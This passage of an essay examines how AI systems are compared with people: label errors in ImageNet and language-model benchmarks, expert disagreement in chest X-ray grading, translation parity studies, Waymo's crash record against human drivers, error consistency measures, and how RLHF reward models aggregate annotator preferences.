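Because System B's mistakes coincide with the answer key's, the correction turns its score of 96% into an impossible true accuracy of 107.5%. The correction isn't safe to use without knowing how often a system makes the same mistakes as the people who made the key.

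Volkov and colleagues' results have something of this pattern. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.33% on the original key and 91.38% on the corrected one. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.54% to 77.64%. On the 2,763 single-class images where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. EVA-02 is still far better overall, but the original key exaggerated its lead by about 5 points. (Part of the change comes from accepting any correct label for an image with several objects. The annotators could also see models' suggestions, which may have influenced them.)

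Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the label errors they had identified didn't change the ranking of ImageNet models. But larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more than smaller ones did. If the share of mislabelled images had been 6 points higher, the smaller ResNet-18 would have outscored ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

As systems improve, wrong labels also make up more of their apparent mistakes. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Where the new annotations gave a clear verdict, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. The group contained about a fifth of all mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object that the models had failed to recognise.

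Incorrect labels are a problem for anyone who makes a harder test by keeping the questions that current systems fail. In ImageNet-Hard, which was made this way, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Careful selection by people seems to help. ImageNet-A, another such test, has an estimated error rate of 10%, no worse than ImageNet's.

### Errors in language-model benchmarks

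Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions that its makers screened against leading models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who got all 99 right would score about 84% against those reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and revise the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

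Errors also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, using a statistical theory from educational testing that relates each answer to the test-taker's ability. Of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. Some of the errors came from older datasets, which the makers of the new benchmarks had copied without checking.

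The effect of benchmark errors on rankings varies. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) corrected part of a benchmark in which systems turn plain questions into database queries. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and some systems moved by up to nine places. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, removing 125 suspect items raised the scores of all 12 models by two or three points and left their order almost unchanged. Wrong answers in the key have little effect on a ranking if they lower every system's score by about the same amount. They still distort a comparison with a fixed human score, since two or three points can easily decide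 whether a model is above or below it.

The auditor in the medical study was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It answered each question before judging the answer key, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, had to agree before a question was flagged. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the 12 models chose the same answer. The second reviewer agreed with the objection to the key on 59 of these. Some of the remaining 35 may be mistakes that the models share, so agreement among models isn't enough to overrule a key. The researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

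It is less clear that a model can correct the answer key when the key records human preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of human choices between two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of 450 flagged choices to be errors, but only 38 were errors according to all three models used in the audit. A clear slip, such as choosing an obviously broken reply, may deserve correction. Otherwise, the right answer is defined as the one people prefer, so a model's disagreement is just a different opinion.

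### When the experts disagree

Even the best available reference label may be nearly worthless for comparing a system with an expert. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a short calculation. It assumes that the label on each yes-or-no question is the majority answer of a group of experts, that any additional expert agrees with the majority with probability p, and that this expert's answers to different questions are independent.

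Taking the test is then like tossing a biased coin N times. The expected share of correct answers is p, and the chance of getting at least r of them right is:

P(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the N answers are right. For a test with 100 questions, the results are:

| Chance of siding with the majority | Expected score | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
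|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin toss) | 50 | 0.00000000056 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0.000016 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.6, scores typically vary by about 5 points around 60, so even a fully qualified expert has almost no chance of reaching 80, which is four standard deviations higher. Someone who answers at random will match or beat the expert about 9% of the time at p = 0.6, but almost never at p = 0.9. If a model and a radiologist both score 60%, both may be good, or the test may be poor at distinguishing good readers from bad ones.

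Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others provided the human baseline. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3, since superseded, on two findings: an enlarged heart and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. In each pair of numbers, Gemini's comes first and the radiologists' average second.

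| Finding and agreement among the five | X-rays | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart: 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| Enlarged heart: 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Enlarged heart: all 5 | 162 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Enlarged heart: overall | 500 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
| Support devices: 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Support devices: 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
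| Support devices: all 5 | 345 | 0.76 / 0.98 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Support devices: overall | 500 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 0.93 |

For enlarged hearts, the F1 gap between Gemini and the radiologists is only 0.02 overall, which looks like parity. On the 162 X-rays where all five reference radiologists agreed, it is 0.35. This is the paper's most striking result, but only six of those X-rays (about 3.7%) showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms, while the radiologists found between four and five on average and raised about two false alarms. F1 is very sensitive to false alarms when true cases are rare. The accuracy gap on the same 162 X-rays was 0.07, almost the same as the 0.06 gap across all X-rays.

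The results for support devices are better evidence. All five radiologists agreed on 345 X-rays, nearly half of which showed a device. On these 345, Gemini's accuracy was 0.26 lower than the radiologists'. On the X-rays where the vote was three to two, its accuracy was only 0.05 lower, and its F1 was higher than theirs.

(The paper's other test, on about 200,000 German mammograms, says less about people. Its "human" answers are drawn at random from the labels that made up the key, so where the two doctors agreed, the human score is perfect by construction.)

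Elangovan and colleagues recommend that when scores fall below about 80%, researchers should report them separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives. That seems right, although the unanimous cases are probably also the easy ones. A system that does worse than the experts on those cases has a real weakness, but a system that matches them there could still do worse on the difficult cases, which only outside evidence, such as a biopsy, can settle.

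The paper is less convincing when it suggests that expected accuracy is about 60% for both people and machines when p is 0.6. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would give a certain answer. A panel of five will have a majority for it 68% of the time, so a system that always gives the more popular answer scores 68%. A single radiologist from the same population matches the panel's majority only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32). The system's lead would show that it is good at predicting the majority, as CheXNet was, and not just lucky. It would not show whether the majority is right.

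### Human parity in translation

In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al.) claimed that a Microsoft system had reached human parity. The claim rested on people's ratings, since a sentence has many good translations and no answer key can list them all. Bilingual crowd workers scored human and machine translations one sentence at a time. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

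This definition is easier to meet when the test is insensitive. Raters who overlook subtle mistakes will give similar scores to a good translation and a slightly worse one, and the difference may be too small to distinguish from noise.

Toral and colleagues reassessed the same translations in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), using both professional translators and non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with one another more than the non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. The original language of the text also mattered. Part of the test set consisted of English articles translated into Chinese, which the system then translated back into English. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better.

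In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk changed how much text the raters saw. Professional translators compared the human and machine versions and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese original, or called it a tie.

| Raters saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
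| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

Raters slightly preferred the machine translation when they saw single sentences, though not significantly, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. One likely reason is inconsistency between sentences. If a machine translates a company's name in three different ways, each sentence may look fine alone, but someone reading the article will think it is about three companies. When raters judged only how well the English read, they preferred the human version in both conditions.

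The Microsoft system had become good enough that the usual way of testing translations could no longer detect its faults, so these experiments don't show that it was poor. Because the system dates from 2018, they also don't show whether current models translate as well as professionals.

### Whole jobs instead of test questions

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects that professionals were paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. There is no answer key, so people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

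The best agent initially scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the increase.

The result shows, as no exam score could, that an AI agent can now do a substantial share of these jobs, from brief to finished product, to a standard that a client has paid for. It doesn't show that AI can do 41% of all freelance work, let alone of all jobs, because the index leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. A client also has to find out which results are good enough, and checking a building plan or repairing a bad one may take much of the time that the agent saved.

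The 41.3% also doesn't measure how close the agent is to human level, because a human wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Suppose a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did every project again. If the judges always preferred one version to the other, the second freelancer would win about half the time, for a score of about 50%. If the judges accepted any work of a professional standard, the second freelancer might score close to 100%. Comparing the agents with people would require hiring a second freelancer to redo the projects.

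## Which errors are acceptable if people also make errors?

Two systems with the same score can make very different mistakes. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 chest X-rays and miss ten tumours. One misses ten small tumours that most radiologists would also have missed. The other misses ten large ones, all in patients with pacemakers, and it repeats this error in every hospital that bought it. Both have an error rate of 1%, so if a specification only requires them to make no more errors than a radiologist, either both pass or both fail.

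The two programs differ in their error profile, meaning which inputs a system gets wrong, how serious the errors are and whom they harm. With software it also matters whether all copies fail together, because a company may run the same program in thousands of cars.

### Four rules that can conflict

The simplest rule allows a machine as many errors as a person makes. It holds machines to no higher standard than society already holds people, and regulators can check compliance against accident records. But it doesn't restrict which kinds of errors the machine makes.

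A stricter rule forbids any error that a competent person would not make. If a child runs out from behind a van, even a careful driver may be unable to stop in time, and most people would excuse the driver. They wouldn't excuse a self-driving car that passes a stopped school bus in daylight. Such an error also suggests that the system lacks an ability everyone assumed it had, which could cause other errors nobody has seen yet.

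Another rule is that no group may end up worse off. Cyclists gain little from a car that protects its passengers better, and they never agreed to take on more risk for the passengers' sake. The British draft principles contain a weaker version, which rules out only a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

Finally, one can choose whatever causes the least total harm, because an injury is just as bad for the victim no matter what kind of mistake caused it.

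Consider an imaginary city that has to choose between its human drivers and three self-driving fleets. The table gives injuries per year.

| | People in cars | Cyclists | Total | Caused by errors a competent driver wouldn't make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Fleet A | 300 | 150 | 450 | 0 |
| Fleet B | 800 | 90 | 890 | 0 |
| Fleet C | 200 | 80 | 280 | 20 |

All three fleets injure fewer people than human drivers do. Fleet A leaves cyclists worse off, and Fleet C makes errors that a competent driver would not make. Only Fleet B satisfies both stricter rules, but choosing it over Fleet C means 610 more injuries a year. Human drivers make errors that a competent driver would not, such as driving drunk, far more often than Fleet C does.

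### Waymo's crash record

The best real evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
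| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

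Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

An independent study reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

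Waymo's advantage in a given city depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Their rate covers a wider area that includes Oakland, and they don't adjust it for unreported crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in the city. The IIHS figures, which also count fewer of Waymo's crashes, give a reduction of about 76%.

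Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, not a careful one. But to match Waymo's record, careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely, since even a careful driver can't avoid many of the crashes that other people cause.

The comparison has other gaps. The cities have little snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the rate in the IIHS data, about 0.022 per million miles, human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody on board. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because crashes in which airbags deployed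 fell by just as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Who is in the remaining crashes

Waymo's crashes also differ in kind from those of human drivers. The next table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
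| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of the remaining crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. The other driver probably hit the Waymo in most of them. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle struck the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo struck another vehicle twice.

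The rule about groups is hard to check because some groups are involved in few crashes. The IIHS study found three crashes between Waymos and cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. The interval for all crashes was only 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's larger dataset now shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, which largely settles the question for them, but it remains open for smaller groups that the crash categories don't separate, such as children or wheelchair users.

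### School buses and roadworks

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. They also drove through construction zones at speed, and Waymo then recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service. Other self-driving cars have obstructed emergency crews.

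People pass stopped school buses too, usually because they are impatient or not looking. A robotaxi doesn't get impatient or look away, so when one passes a stopped bus, the cause must be something else, and every car with the same software probably has the same fault.

Crash statistics are a poor way to find such faults. They don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks a fire engine. The rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could therefore be accurate even if the cars endanger children near school buses in ways that careful drivers wouldn't. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways.

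American agencies have changed how companies report crashes and have investigated how the cars drive. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports so that companies no longer had to report every scrape, which made the reports easier to compare with police records. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) still describes the system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to disclose their mileage. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

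In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told self-driving car companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for the cars and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Like the British draft, this would add requirements for how the cars behave, alongside the evidence about how often they crash. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal.

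### Do machines fail on the same items as people?

Applying the rule about competent people requires knowing whether a machine's errors resemble human ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency as a measure. It is Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two classifiers. If their errors are independent, the expected share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is:

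c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the two radiologists, with c_obs as the observed agreement. With 100 images, each classifier makes ten errors, and κ depends on how many they share:

| Images both get wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
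| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with image networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency (κ) averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. If each classifier got ten out of 100 images wrong, these values would mean about four shared errors between two people, fewer than two between a person and either network, and more than seven between the two networks.

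Later vision models are closer to people. Li and colleagues found values between 0.15 and 0.45 in 2025, but still considered the differences large. People also differ a lot from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), values for pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, with an average of 0.489.

A low κ can also mean that the machine is more accurate than people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must approach 0 as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a person misclassifies 10 and a model misclassifies only one of those 10. Then c_obs is 0.91, c_exp is 0.892, and κ is only 0.17, although the model never fails where the person succeeds. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low κ values reported in 2020 at least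 partly to differences in accuracy between people and networks.

So κ doesn't really test the rule about competent people. Testing that rule requires a one-way comparison, the share of the machine's errors that competent people would also make, which is 100% in this example. Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is.

Errors that resemble human ones aren't always desirable either. If a radiologist and a program each miss ten of 100 tumours independently, they miss only about one in common. If their error consistency is 0.44, they miss five in common. A program that checks a doctor's work is more useful if it fails on different cases than the doctor does. But pedestrians and other drivers have to anticipate what a self-driving car will do, which is easier if it fails in familiar ways.

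### Easy questions with unreliable answers

Current general-purpose models also make mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can measure whether a model succeeds consistently.

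The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. On the visual questions in *HumanSightBench*, the best of eight models found the right answer within three tries only 65.6% of the time.

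Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one model had failed them and partly because a failure would look absurd, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. People would also make mistakes occasionally if they had to count mugs all day. But the results matter for anyone planning to run a model unattended, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be right.

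### When every copy fails at once

Asking the same model again may not catch a mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on 300 images, asking them to follow a path and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model, which would be unlikely if the errors were random.

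Errors that happen together can do much more harm than the same number spread out. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each breaks down on one day in 100. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten cars stop on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. If they share a cause, there may be no breakdowns for 99 days, and then all 1,000 cars stop at once. The average is ten a day in both cases, but only the second could block ambulances across the whole city.

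Something similar happened on a small scale in San Francisco in December 2025. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how a substation fire knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and groups of cars stood still with their hazard lights flashing. The fleet still got through more than 7,000 dark junctions with no crashes or injuries. Each request was reasonable on its own, and the trouble arose because so many cars needed help at the same time.

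Because Waymo's cars share software, the company can update the entire fleet once it corrects how they respond to school buses, whereas nobody can correct every impatient human driver at once. A faulty update can spread just as quickly, though.

### Do fewer injuries settle the matter?

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks people hold machines to an unfair standard. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare a self-driving car with an idealised version of themselves. He notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that such deaths weren't news on the day of the San Francisco blackout. A national total is a poor comparison for one company's fleet, but the crash rates per mile support his argument. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly argues in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that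 people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video.

Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars that could replace them now would injure 10% fewer. If a version that injures 90% fewer will arrive in ten years anyway, starting now prevents 100 injuries a year until then, or 1,000 in total.

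This argument assumes that early failures won't delay the better version. If a shocking crash led the city to ban self-driving cars and put off the better version by two years, the delay would lead to 2 × 900 = 1,800 injuries, more than the early start had prevented. Teoh and colleagues recall two such crashes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The crashes damaged public confidence and led both programmes to shut down. So even someone who only wants to minimise total harm has a reason to give extra weight to failures that seem alien or inexplicable.

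A crash record predicts future crashes only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions. A system that fails to recognise a stopped school bus may also misunderstand other situations, and a new city or a snowstorm may expose more of them. A low crash rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles is only weak evidence about how the cars would handle those situations. It is also weak evidence about the danger of a failure that all the cars share but that has not yet occurred during an emergency where it would cause harm.

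Other critics object to the human benchmark itself. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". This objection is a good reason to demand further improvement, but not to prefer human drivers in the meantime.

On the present evidence, taking Waymo's cars off the streets where they already operate would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. If human drivers had covered the same 271 million miles and crashed at the average rate, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes, 55 of them serious. That comparison already includes any injuries caused by Waymo's strange errors on those streets. This doesn't excuse the errors, and regulators can keep the cars running while setting a deadline for fixing the response to school buses. They can also require separate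 tests before the cars drive on freeways or in snow, where the existing record provides much less evidence of their safety.

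## What goes wrong when correctness means what people prefer?

Developers can't look up which of two chatbot replies is better the way they can look up whether a car may legally pass a stopped school bus. Instead, they ask people which reply they prefer and train the chatbot to produce replies that people would choose, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

When a user wants a birthday poem, the correct output is whichever poem people prefer. But developers also use preferences to judge answers to questions that have a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of replies from many chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second reply. That preference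 is only evidence of who the president was, but it enters the training data in the same form as a preference between two poems.

### How choices become a training target

RLHF usually has three stages:

1. People write good replies to sample prompts, and a language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and an annotator chooses one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score.
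3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Comparisons are useful because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

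P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 75% of annotators choose A over B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score must be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. If 60% choose B over a third reply, C, then B's score is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than C's. A's score is therefore about 1.5 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 82% of people would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared the two. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means that people prefer a reply to the alternatives, not that the reply is good.

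The third stage maximises the average score minus a penalty, τ × D. D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might start producing odd text that the reward model scores highly. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/τ), where r is the reply's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

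If the original model gave A and B equally often, training with τ = 1 makes the odds of A 3 to 1, the same as among the annotators. With τ = 0.2 the odds are 3⁵ = 243 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 99.6% of the time, even though a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

### Sixty people against forty

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score for everybody. But people's choices can depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted this way then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a reply one point each time a voter places it above another reply.

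In their notation, p(a, b) is the share of choices in which a beats b, and the Borda count of a is its average win rate over all n options:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b)

Under the theorem, r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of options, unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

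The main step of the proof uses the fact that when the scores fit the choices as well as possible, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit). An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual totals.

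Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. More data won't correct this, because no set of scores, one for each option, can reproduce all three results.

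The outcome also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developers had left C out, A would have won 60 to 40. Adding a reply to the comparisons can therefore change which of the others wins.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the replies are for. If A, B and C are restaurants for an office dinner, and A is a steakhouse while the 40 are vegetarians, B is a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice. Choosing B would be a fault if the organiser had promised to follow the majority, or if a chatbot were advising one person at a time, since it could ask whether the user eats meat. If A is the true answer to a factual question, B's broader appeal is irrelevant.

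Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes each of 80 richer students worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 poorer students better off by 10. The average benefit is (200 − 80) / 100 = 1.2 units, yet students prefer the reply without the information by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But the Borda order does match the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage, because it stops a small group with extreme views from outweighing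 everyone else.

People can also manipulate the result. If the 60 who want A pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. Paid annotators seldom know enough about the other votes to try this, but an organised group of users might. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often build in a voting rule this way without meaning to choose one.

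Ranking replies may be the wrong task when several are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts, with three people judging three replies to each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. For example, the question of when Malaysia became independent could be answered with 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua and colleagues see the 79% as evidence that picking a single winner hides valid alternatives, some rooted in different cultural perspectives. But the participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if those approvals had been distributed at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted replies, and is little evidence of cultural differences.

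### Are the answers preferences at all?

All of this takes for granted that annotators have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't, and point to sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. They divide annotators' responses into four categories:

- Non-attitudes: the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.
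- Constructed preferences: the annotator forms a view on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.
- Measurement artifacts: the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or a reply that the annotator didn't read.
- Genuine preferences: the answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

A genuine preference should usually stay the same when researchers repeat the question later, reword it or swap the order of the replies, and it should fit the person's answers to related questions. These tests can't detect when people understand the question differently from each other but each answers consistently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

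In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where an annotator gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a chatbot's standard response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

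All 44 cases had already failed the test, so they don't show that 57% of the preferences in PRISM are empty. The classification depended on the researchers' view of which subjects people could have preferences about.

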